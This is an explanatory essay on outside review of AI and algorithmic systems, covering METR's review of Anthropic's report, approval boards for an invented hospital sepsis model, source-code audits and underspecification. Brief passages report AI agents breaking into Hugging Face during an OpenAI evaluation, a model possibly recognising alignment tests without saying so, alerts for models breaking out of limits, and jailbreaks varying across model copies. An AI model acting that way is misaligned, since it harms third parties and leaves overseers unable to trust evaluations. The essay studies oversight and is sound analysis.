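An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. The final version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 are new, and Anthropic answered some of the earlier ones without changing the report, so the drop doesn't show how many errors were corrected. METR calls a problem significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the key conclusion, and critical if it would probably change that conclusion. METR found no critical problems and agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was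 too confident in its alignment tests, because the model might have learned to recognise a test without ever writing that it had done so.

METR, the second reader, wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation went into training Opus 4 than into training earlier models.

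### Ten flaws or eighteen

How much a board adds depends on whether it examines the system itself or only reads the evaluating team's report. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 flaws and the team misses 20 of them. A board that examines the system might catch 10 of those 20, while a board that reads only the report might catch 2, because most of the missed flaws leave no trace in it.

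flaws left = 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10

flaws left = 20 × (1 − 0.1) = 18

The difference between the two boards comes from whether they can see anything the team did not write down, even if their members are equally capable and their meetings equally long.

Even the first figure is high, because it is based on the assumption that the board finds the flaws the team missed as easily as the ones the team caught. The 20 it missed are probably harder to find. If the other 80 are obvious and these 20 are subtle, a board that catches all the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones will look impressive but find nothing the team hadn't already caught.

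The hospital can estimate how many flaws remain by a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, throw them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the team and the board each search the system without seeing the other's list. Suppose the team finds 80 flaws and the board finds 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The board has found half of the team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws:

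total ≈ 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

Together they have found 90, so about 10 remain.

But suppose that 48 of the 50 flaws the board found are also on the team's list. The same formula gives a total of about 83, and the two groups have found 82. The hospital would conclude that about one flaw remains, when there could still be 18. The method fails when both groups overlook the same flaws. The hospital can't tell from the lists whether a large overlap means that few flaws remain or that the board thinks exactly like the team. Adding an intensive-care nurse to the board makes it more believable that few remain than adding a second statistician would.

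### Advice without a veto

METR had no power over Anthropic. The company had already released both models, so even a damning review could not have stopped a launch. Anthropic also had the right to read METR's text before publication to protect confidential information, though it made no changes to the text. Anthropic corrected its own report anyway. OpenAI, similarly, accepted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

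Reviewers can be heard without a veto, but companies seem readier to accept advice that improves a report than advice that limits their freedom to decide. OpenAI added several of the checks METR wanted but didn't share the thresholds that would have let outsiders hold it to a decision. This apparent preference is an impression rather than a finding, because there are only two reviews of this kind to compare.

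A veto might also make the reviewer less well informed. Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence and let it contact staff privately, but might have been less open with a reviewer who could block a product. However, a board with a veto can refuse to approve anything until it gets the evidence, which an adviser can't do.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal but works in a similar way to an outside adviser. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on models that might enable severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership can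 decide without the group's participation, and the framework states explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The group's recommendation is therefore not a sign-off. Members who disagree with the chief executive about a launch also have to consider whether they will keep their seats next year. One clear advantage of the arrangement is that everyone knows who made the decision.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors sits above the leadership. It became an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse a decision "where necessary", but no model has to wait for the committee's approval.

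OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, requires a written justification for why a model's risks are acceptable. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, "as available and appropriate", on outside experts. It must also include foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. A hospital could adopt this last requirement whatever powers it gives its board. For example, it could write "We accept the model as long as doctors keep entering antibiotic orders the way they do now", so that the next manager would know when to reopen the decision.

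A useful compromise between advice and a veto is to let the director overrule the board only if she gives her reasons in writing to the hospital's trustees, who can dismiss her. A determined director could still overrule the board, but it would be awkward to do so merely because a vendor's discount was about to expire.

### What an early refusal saves

It seems obvious that an early refusal is cheaper, but an early gate also costs something, and it has to earn that back.

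Suppose a board meeting on the sepsis model's design costs the hospital $5,000 in staff time. Suppose also that the board wrongly stops 5% of sound systems, and that each wrong stop costs $40,000 in delay and repeated work. These mistakes add about $2,000 to the average cost of a review. If the board refuses a bad system at this stage, the hospital saves the $140,000 it would have spent on testing and a pilot.

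7,000 / 140,000 = 5%

Requiring the board's approval is worthwhile if at least one system in 20 is a bad one that the board would stop but the evaluating team would approve. That seems likely for a hospital buying its first few models from unfamiliar vendors, but probably not for a small update to a model the hospital has used for years.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the premise. The company tightened the security of its training and testing environments after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. By then the research was well under way. The security work caused significant costs and delays, and many of the affected jobs stayed paused until staff could move them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training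 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Nobody knows what building the environments to the higher standard from the start would have cost, so this case only illustrates the premise.

The criteria for each stage also need to be set before a system reaches it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A board meeting at that point has to set its standard while the system is awaiting approval, and its members will know which standard the system would pass.

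The board is more likely to reject a good design at an early stage, when it knows least. A design that looks odd on paper may work, but nobody will find out if the board stops it. At early stages, the board should therefore reject a design only for flaws that no test result could excuse, such as obvious leakage.

### Delay

Wrong stops add up across gates. If each gate wrongly stops 5% of sound systems, and the mistakes at one gate have nothing to do with those at the next, the share of sound systems that four gates stop at least once is

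1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The true figure could be lower. If the board always stops the same 5% of systems, perhaps because one member distrusts a certain method, four gates stop no more systems than one. A stop also often means a month's delay rather than a rejection. But if a sound sepsis model would save four patients a year, holding it back for three months would result in one more death on average.

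The US military has recently tried to make approvers consider the harm that delay can cause. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones, under which commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials are to give interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. The memorandum covers equipment that soldiers need urgently and isn't specific to learned systems, but a hospital board could adopt all of these rules.

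They would need one adjustment for a learned system, where "the same use" should include the same kind of patients and the same record-keeping habits.

The board also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If silence counts as approval, a busy board will approve requests it hasn't read, and if it counts as refusal, the board can block a system without giving a reason. Under the drone memorandum, a request that gets no response for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office, which avoids both problems as long as somebody there has time to read it.

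The right default also depends on what the system does while it waits. OpenAI's monitoring software raises alerts about models that may be breaking out of their limits. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Stopping is a sensible default there because staff can restart a training run the next day. The hospital can similarly leave the model in shadow mode until the board answers, while the testers continue collecting evidence.

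### Expertise, blame and rubber stamps

Few people understand a given system well, and most of them have either built it or tested it, so the people left to serve on the board may know too little to object. This is a serious worry because the trained reviewers in Ebadian and colleagues' study often preferred the flawed design, even with the differences highlighted. The Pentagon's senior officials get help from a working group with representatives of several offices (DefenseScoop, 2023). This makes the officials better informed, but it moves much of the judgement to people whose names don't appear on the decision.

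A board can be useful without matching the testers' knowledge, though. The nurse may know nothing about AUROC, but she knows that doctors on her ward often give antibiotics before entering the order. The testers may have assumed the reverse. The board does need at least one member who can follow the statistics and won't accept jargon as an answer.

A separate board makes it harder to assign responsibility. When a patient dies after the model fails to raise an alert, the testers can point to the board's approval, the board can reply that it relied on the testers, and the director can say that she followed both. The testers may also work less carefully if they know that someone will check after them. In the invented example, suppose that the team misses 40 flaws instead of 20 because there is a board. The board that searches for flaws itself then leaves 20, the same number as with no board,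 while the board that reads only the report leaves 36.

Each group should sign a different statement. The testers state that they ran the tests as planned and reported every failure. The board states that the evidence is strong enough for this use. The director accepts the remaining risk. If something goes wrong, an investigator can ask which of these statements was false. A shared statement such as "all parties have reviewed the findings" would make that impossible.

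The hardest objection to answer is that the board may become a rubber stamp, because a board that approves everything may still be doing its job. Vendors might withdraw bad systems once they see the board's questions, or the testers might reject them first, so the refusal rate alone is poor evidence of how carefully the board reviews systems. The number of changes the board has asked for is better evidence, though a board can inflate it with trivial requests. The hospital could also test the board with planted errors, as it might test its evaluators. It would have to warn the board in advance that it might do this, and plant errors rarely enough that members don't waste time hunting for them.

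### Every gate, or only the irreversible ones

The more stages a board has to approve, the more likely it is to rubber-stamp them. A board with 20 hours can give ten hours to each of two stages or five to each of four. Its statistician could rerun part of the analysis in ten hours, but may only have time to read the summary in five.

The table compares the options, using the same invented numbers and assuming that a board with fewer gates reviews all the work since its last meeting.

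| Arrangement | Flaws left out of 100 | Sound systems the board wrongly stops at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating team alone | 20 | None |
| Board that reads only the report, at four gates | 18 | About 18.5% |
| Board that searches for itself, at four gates | 10 | About 18.5% |
| Board that searches for itself, at two gates | 10 | About 10% |

The arrangement in the second row has the worst trade-off, because it causes almost as much delay as the most thorough one but catches only two flaws. Many real committees probably resemble it, because it is easier to circulate a report than to give members access to a system.

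Going from four gates to two nearly halves the number of times the board wrongly stops a project. It need not let more flaws through, but the board will find some of them later, when they are harder to fix. Two gates are therefore enough where mistakes made between them are easy to undo. For example, if the evaluating team wrongly passes a design and then finds the problem in a trial run on old records, the hospital has lost a few weeks.

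Some steps can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, nobody can take back the copies. A weapon may kill the wrong people the first time soldiers use it. Opening the reserved test data is less dramatic but also irreversible, because the testers and the vendor can't forget the results.

This gives the hospital two natural points for approval. The board should approve the design and the test plan together, just before the testers run the model on patient records they have held back. It should meet again before nurses start to receive alerts or the hospital commits to paying. Between those points, the testers can apply the stated criteria themselves and send the board a short note, and any member can call an extra meeting in response. If the vendor retrains the model, it goes back to the first approval.

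An AI company has to place its approval gates earlier than a hospital does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A single veto just before external deployment could come too late for a model that can attack other people's computers, because such a model can do irreversible harm as soon as someone connects it to tools and a network. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an evaluation. The decision to start using such a model inside the company therefore needs approval at least as much as the decision to sell it.

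In some cases, a board should approve every stage. A team that has never evaluated a learned system will make early mistakes that it can't recognise, and an experimental treatment can injure a patient in any phase of testing. A step can also become hard to reverse without anyone deciding that it should. If the sepsis pilot runs for a year, nurses will start to rely on the alerts, the ward may cut the hourly checks that the model seems to make unnecessary, and the board will have to decide at its second meeting whether to take away something people already use. The hospital should set an end date for the pilot when it approves the test plan, and switch the alerts off on that date unless the board has met.

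## What source code settles in a learned system and what it leaves to training

The hospital's board could have someone read the sepsis model's source code before it approves the design. Suppose the vendor agrees and gives an auditor the training code, the code that applies the formula to today's patients, and the evaluation code, but no weights and no patient records. She can answer some of the board's questions in a day, but not others, even if she reads for a year.

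### What an auditor can read

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), an article by computer scientists and lawyers, describes what people can learn about a program without running it. They can establish what data it takes in, what kind of output it can produce, and where it treats some inputs differently, such as at a threshold or in a special case. The auditor might find the following in the invented vendor's code.

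| In the code | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program loads 40 fields, including "antibiotic ordered", but not race | Race cannot affect the score directly | Whether another field, such as postcode, acts as a substitute for race |
| It drops hospital stays shorter than 12 hours | The training data exclude patients who died or went home within 12 hours | How the model scores such patients |
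| It dates sepsis from the first treatment order | The model learns to predict what doctors do | How long after the real onset doctors usually act |
| In training, a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm | The vendor chose to put up with false alarms | How many there will be |
| A score of six triggers an alert | A score of five never does | Which patients will reach six |
| Hospice patients never trigger alerts | This holds whatever the weights are | Whether staff record hospice care correctly |

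The firmest conclusions from source code are about what the system cannot do. If the program never loads a field, training cannot make the model use it directly. Conclusions about the hand-written exception for hospice patients are nearly as firm, because the exception applies after the model has produced its score.

The reward is harder to read from the source code of a large language model. Developers often train such a model by having a second learned model grade its answers. The training code then shows where the grades come from, but which answers get good grades depends on the second model's weights.

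Readers also miss things that are in the code. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to find that kind of error missed it too. A more careful reader could have found Heartbleed in the code, but the code of a learned system may not contain what the reader is looking for.

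### What training adds

Two lines summarise how the vendor's system gets its behaviour:

w = T(D, s)

risk = f(x, w)

T is the training code, D the training data, s the random numbers that the training code uses (for example, to set the starting weights), w the finished weights, f the formula and x a patient's details. The auditor has T and f, but she can't work out w without D and s. Even if the vendor gave her both, she would have to run T, not just read it, to find w.

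The random starting weights can matter even in a model this simple. Suppose that in the training data, doctors always order antibiotics and a blood culture together, so the two yes/no fields are always equal. The data then determine the sum of the two weights, say 3, but not how it is divided between them. Because the fields are identical, training adjusts both weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between their starting values remains at the end.

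The hospital now changes its routine, and nurses take a blood culture from every feverish patient on arrival, before a doctor has formed an opinion. One patient has had a culture but no antibiotic order, and the patient's other details add up to z = −3.

| Weight on antibiotics | Weight on blood culture | Risk for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | about 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | about 18% |
| 0 | 3 | 50% |

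All three versions give exactly the same risk for each patient in the old records, so no test on those records could tell them apart. The example slightly understates what the auditor could learn from the training code, since real programs often start from weights near zero or include a rule that divides the weight evenly. But a large neural network can fit the same data in far more ways, and there is usually no rule that would let her predict which one training will find.

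### One hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much such random choices can matter. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs used the same code and data, and differed only in the starting weights of a small final component and the order of the training examples.

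The 100 copies looked interchangeable on ordinary test items. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and each pair gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items on average.

The researchers then used a diagnostic test on which a model does badly if it relies on a shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence implies a second whenever it contains all of the second sentence's words. In one group of items, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

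| Items | Lowest score among 100 copies | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the diagnostic items, so even the best copy had barely learned to tell subject from object. Still, a copy that is always wrong about this differs greatly from one that is right two times out of three, and an auditor could not tell them apart by reading their training code, which is identical.

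Every copy failed on the misleading passives, and scores were fairly consistent across copies in five of the test's six main categories. The shared code and data determined much of the behaviour, including some of the mistakes, but nobody could have told from the code which parts would vary.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that copies would differ more if someone also repeated BERT's original training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this. On the diagnostic items where the shortcuts fail, two models agreed 88.3% of the time if they came from the same original training run and 81.9% if they didn't.

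### Flaws every copy shares and flaws that vary

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and looked for it in other fields. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the process selects only for that score, which one it returns is arbitrary.

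Researchers retrained models while changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. They then ran stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover, and looked for differences between the copies. Such differences point to underspecification, whereas if every copy gets worse by the same amount, the cause is probably a mismatch between the training data and real use. The researchers found underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

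They contrast this with structural failures, which come from the data and affect every copy. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and one model trained on photographs of marked lesions relied heavily on the ink. The most accurate possible model for those photographs would use the ink too, because it shows which lesions the surgeon suspected.

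"Antibiotic ordered" is the same kind of input as the ink. An auditor who knows when doctors place the order can suspect it without seeing the weights. But the split between antibiotics and blood cultures is underspecified, and she couldn't work out how it came out however well she knew the ward. Code review is therefore much better at catching structural flaws, and it catches them only when the reader knows how people create the data.

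### Does this still hold for current models?

BERT is far smaller and older than the language models of 2026, so little can be inferred about them from the size of McCoy's spread. More recent work has mostly used small models, because repeating even the later stages of training is expensive for a large one, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

Ordinary scores usually vary little between runs. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of a standard method scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to use unfamiliar software libraries. It repeated the whole process, including making new training data, four times for each of three models, and the standard deviations were between 0.33 and 1.49 percentage points.

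*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports on AI agents that tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 5.6 points in mathematics and another 6.9 in programming. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. A developer who compares one run of a new recipe with one run of an old one may therefore be reporting a difference due to chance.

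These are mostly ordinary tests, on which McCoy's copies also agreed. Differences between identically trained models in unusual situations are more relevant, and there is at least one such difference that matters for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the prompts that defeat one copy's refusals may not defeat another's.

The random seed may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. The models converged less reliably on rare words than on common ones. If behaviour follows the same pattern, which is a guess, the largest models would differ from one another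 less in everyday use than in the rare cases that evaluators worry about.

None of this work repeats the full training of a leading commercial model, so it doesn't show how much two copies of such a model, trained from the same code, would differ. The hospital doesn't need to know this, because it can test the one copy it will use. Retraining requires a new test, even if the vendor shows that it changed no code. The hospital should also ask how many copies the vendor trained and how it picked this one, because the training code won't contain that information.

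### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues were replying to legal scholars who wanted more transparency about the programs that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. Desai's slides, *Algorithms and The Law* (2014), summarise the critics' starting point, that algorithms now help to make decisions in sensitive areas such as health care, employment and credit. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code, the most obvious form of transparency, is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

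Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because experts overlook errors, and because the code of a learned system reveals the learning method but not the rule that the system learned. A person who has read the published rule can also still wonder whether the agency applied it in her case. This problem is worse when the decision involves chance. If an agency picks people for tax audits at random, an official could rerun the program until it picks someone he dislikes, and the code would still look fair.

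Publishing a decision rule is often unnecessary because an agency can prove some things about the rule while keeping it secret. Before it knows whose cases will come up, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule. Nobody can read the rule from the commitment, but the agency can't change the rule later without being caught. A court can then inspect the rule privately and check that the agency used the same one for everyone. The agency can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule, even to the court.

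These tools show that an agency applied a rule consistently, which Kroll and colleagues distinguish from showing that the rule is good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so a program can pass every technical check and still discriminate. One example would be a sepsis model trained on the records of patients whom doctors tended to treat late.

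Kroll and colleagues defend some secrecy on the grounds that tax cheats could exploit a published audit rule and that lenders have legitimate trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, respond that decision-makers can use these arguments to hide that they are serving themselves. Neither argument is strong in the hospital's case, because patients have no reason to fake their heart rates and a confidentiality agreement protects the vendor's secrets.

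A vendor could misuse "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a reason to show nothing, but an insufficient check can still be well worth doing. Kroll himself later argued, in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that policies should make known the assumptions and choices behind a system and the grounds for judging it adequate. An auditor can find much of this in training code.

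### What computability theory rules out

Kroll and colleagues also cite a mathematical limit on checking programs. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Rice's theorem later extended this result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

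Auditing is still possible, because this only rules out a single method that works on every program, and the auditor has just one program to check. The sepsis formula consists of 40 multiplications, some additions and one exponential, so it always stops, and its result always lies between 0 and 1. Kroll and colleagues likewise note that testing can be very useful for establishing specific facts about restricted kinds of programs, even though no test works for all programs.

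Developers can also make programs easier to check. Some programming languages make the mistake behind Heartbleed impossible, and engineers have used related methods to ensure that guidance software for aircraft and rockets never crashes.

For learned systems, the number of possible inputs is usually a bigger obstacle than computability. A model that takes 60 yes/no facts about a patient has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 36,000 years. In ordinary software, reading the code can reduce the number of tests needed. If the code treats everyone over 65 alike, one test covers them all. A neural network rarely has such groups, because every input can slightly change the effect of every other.

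### Is the code she read the code that ran?

The vendor could show the auditor one program and install another, for example if the engineers mistakenly sent her last month's version. She can check for this in several steps.

1. During the audit, she computes a cryptographic hash of each file, including the weights file, which she can fingerprint without studying its contents. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. She keeps the list where the vendor cannot edit it.
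2. She builds the program from the source code herself and compares its hash with that of the program on the hospital's server. She needs the same versions of all the supporting software, or the hashes will differ for innocent reasons.
3. She compares the settings on the live server with the ones she reviewed. Somebody may have changed the alert threshold from six to eight without touching the code.
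4. She picks past scores at random from the live system, feeds the recorded inputs into her own copy, and checks that she gets the same scores.

The third step is easy to forget. Kroll and colleagues warn that changing the version of a single piece of supporting software can radically change what a line of code does, and that some programs behave differently depending on the time of day.

The fourth step is the most convincing because it tests what happened to real patients. If 300 randomly chosen scores all match, she can rule out a mismatch rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But she has to trust the log of inputs and scores, which someone can rewrite, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the alerts that nurses received.

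None of these steps shows that the training code she read produced the weights in use. The vendor may have tidied up the code after training, or trained on different data. Running the training again may settle this for a small model, if the vendor saved the data and the seed. For a large model it costs too much, and even with the same seed the result may not match exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A close match on the overall score wouldn't prove much either, since nearly all of McCoy's copies matched on that score.

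The link between the weights and their training is much easier to record when training happens. The vendor can then hash the data, code, seed and finished weights and deposit the hashes with someone else. If the vendor didn't do this, the auditor should say that she has matched the installed program to its code but not the weights to their training.

### How much the antibiotic field matters

She has found "antibiotic ordered" in the list of inputs and confirmed that the installed program reads it. She still doesn't know its weight, because that depends on the vendor's data, and the same code can produce different weights from different data. If the old records came from a hospital where surgeons routinely ordered antibiotics before operations, an order would be weak evidence of sepsis, and training might give the field a weight of 0.1. An order would then raise a patient's odds of sepsis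 by about 11%. If the records came from wards where doctors ordered antibiotics only when they suspected sepsis, the weight might be 3, and an order would multiply the odds by 20.

Inspecting the weights would answer the question directly, but she can also answer it with two runs of the model. She knows from the code that the formula adds up the inputs separately, so the antibiotic field changes z by the same amount for every patient. The testers can take one patient, run the model with the field set to "no" and then to "yes", and convert the two risks back to z. If the risk goes from 4.7% to 50%, z has gone from −3 to 0 and the weight is 3. In a neural network, the same two runs would show the field's effect on that patient only, and the testers would have to repeat them for many others.

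When the vendor removes the field and retrains the model, the auditor can confirm from the new code that the field is gone. She should then look for "blood culture taken" in the list of inputs and ask the testers to switch that input on and off.

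## What source-code audits have found

The hospital's auditor can ask the vendor for files because the hospital has not paid yet. Most people who have audited a system's code had less leverage. Some had to go to court to get the source code, and others had only the compiled program. They found undisclosed rules, questionable inputs and programming errors, but they often had to run the system to learn whether a finding mattered.

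### Rules nobody had disclosed

From 2011, New York City's crime laboratory used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) on DNA samples that contained material from several people. FST estimated how much more probable such a mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. The laboratory's employees developed the program, and the city used it in about 1,350 criminal cases before phasing it out in 2017, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

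For more than five years, defence teams asked without success for an expert to review the program, even when they offered to keep the code confidential. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether to admit the expert testimony, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She ordered the laboratory to give it to the defence but barred both sides from sharing or discussing it. She lifted that restriction the next year at ProPublica's request, according to its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, and the code is now online.

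The expert review found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed, which dropped part of the data in some samples before the program calculated the result. Programs like FST multiply together the ratios they compute at several locations on the DNA, so dropping one location can greatly change the result. For example, if a suspect's ratios at four locations are 10, 8, 5 and 0.02, the last is strong evidence that he did not contribute to the sample. Dropping it raises the product from 8 to 400.

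all four locations: 10 × 8 × 5 × 0.02 = 8

without the last: 10 × 8 × 5 = 400

Dropping a location could help or hurt the suspect, depending on whether that location counted against him, so a reader of the code could not tell which side the function favoured overall. *The Right To Confront Your Accuser* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured the function's effect on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%) and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The laboratory already had the samples that would have revealed this problem. Losing one location may leave a report's conclusion unchanged, so the finding doesn't mean that a quarter of FST's reports misled a court.

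Volkswagen's cheating first came to light through road tests. Researchers drove diesel cars with measuring equipment on board and found far more nitrogen oxides than laboratory tests had suggested, but the measurements did not reveal the cause. In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in *How They Did It*. They had no source code, so they analysed the compiled engine software, which they got from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums.

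Regulators test a car on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The software contained outlines of these schedules and continually compared them with the distance the car had covered. The emission controls worked properly while the car stayed within an outline, but once it went outside, the software switched the engine to a dirtier mode. A later version for the Passat also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver doesn't need to steer on rollers.

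Contag and colleagues then wrote a program that searched for the same pattern in other engine software. According to counts quoted in *How they did it* (jmason, 2017), the program finished analysing 924 files and found the detection code in 406, but only 333 of those had at least one outline switched on. Car manufacturers enable the function by entering parameters, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, so someone who read the code but not the settings could wrongly conclude that a car uses the function.

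The researchers also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It let the emission controls run for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many official tests. Reading the software reveals this time limit but not why someone chose it. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that testing cars on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

People wrote every rule in FST and the engine software, so a patient reader could find the rules. Neither is a learned system, but both are useful comparisons because every learned system is surrounded by written code that filters its inputs and overrides its outputs, and a vendor could hide a function like FST's there. The hospital's auditor, for example, could find a line that drops unusual heart rates before the model runs. The readers of FST had the whole rule but still needed test samples to learn how often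 it applied.

### Inputs and weights in welfare-fraud scores

Since 2010, the French family-benefits agency, CNAF, has given everyone who receives family or housing benefits a risk score between zero and one, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). The agency uses the scores to pick people for checks. By January 2026, it was analysing personal data on more than 32 million people each month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, is one of 25 organisations asking France's highest administrative court to ban the system.

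La Quadrature du Net got the code through freedom-of-information law. La Quadrature du Net (2022) complained that CNAF's publications contained little or nothing about the score's variables or their weights. Late that year, it and another group persuaded the French commission on access to official documents that CNAF should release the code of earlier versions, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*. La Quadrature du Net later published the code with the variables and their weights.

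CNAF's score is a logistic regression, like the invented sepsis model, so its formula and weights are the entire model. With them, La Quadrature du Net could make up typical households and calculate their scores. Having a low income, being unemployed, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits each increase a score. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, also found systematically higher scores for single parents and people who struggle to pay their bills.

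La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* recounts that a former director of the agency called the algorithm "neutral" and even "the opposite of discrimination", arguing that nobody can explain why it picks a particular file. That premise is false, because anyone can now use the published weights to calculate what raised a score.

One of the agency's anti-fraud managers had put forward a better defence years before the algorithm existed. Benefits for people in insecure circumstances depend on their family, money and work, which change often. Each change is a chance to report something late or wrongly, which results in an overpayment. A formula that accurately predicts overpayments would therefore give poor people high scores even if they were no less honest than anyone else. This explains the pattern, but it also means the score partly measures how complicated a person's benefits are. Whether that justifies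 more checks on disabled people is a legal and moral question.

The weights also can't show how accurate the score is. To find out, CNAF would have to check people at random and compare the results for different groups with their scores. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that it has never audited the model for bias. The code that campaigners won the right to see came from earlier versions of the model, so CNAF can respond to any finding by saying that the current version is different.

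In 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam began to rank welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud, using a model built from hundreds of small decision trees. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the source code and what inputs the model used, which ranged from people's addresses to their mental health history and hobbies. A reader can object to some of these inputs without knowing how the model uses them. But the list doesn't show whether being young raises or lowers a person's score, because one tree may use age only if she lives alone and another only if she has children.

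The journalists later got the trained model too, after a year of negotiations. They then got the training data by accident when city officials sent them charts without realising that the charts' source code contained the data, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

With these, Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* could rebuild and run the system. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score, according to the article that Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. In an account for the Pulitzer Center, the journalists said they had proved ethnic and gender discrimination. They certainly showed that the model treated these groups differently. It is harder to establish whether the model also exaggerated the groups' real rate of fraud, because its training data recorded the results of past investigations.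 If caseworkers had investigated some groups more readily than others, the data would reflect that as well as actual fraud.

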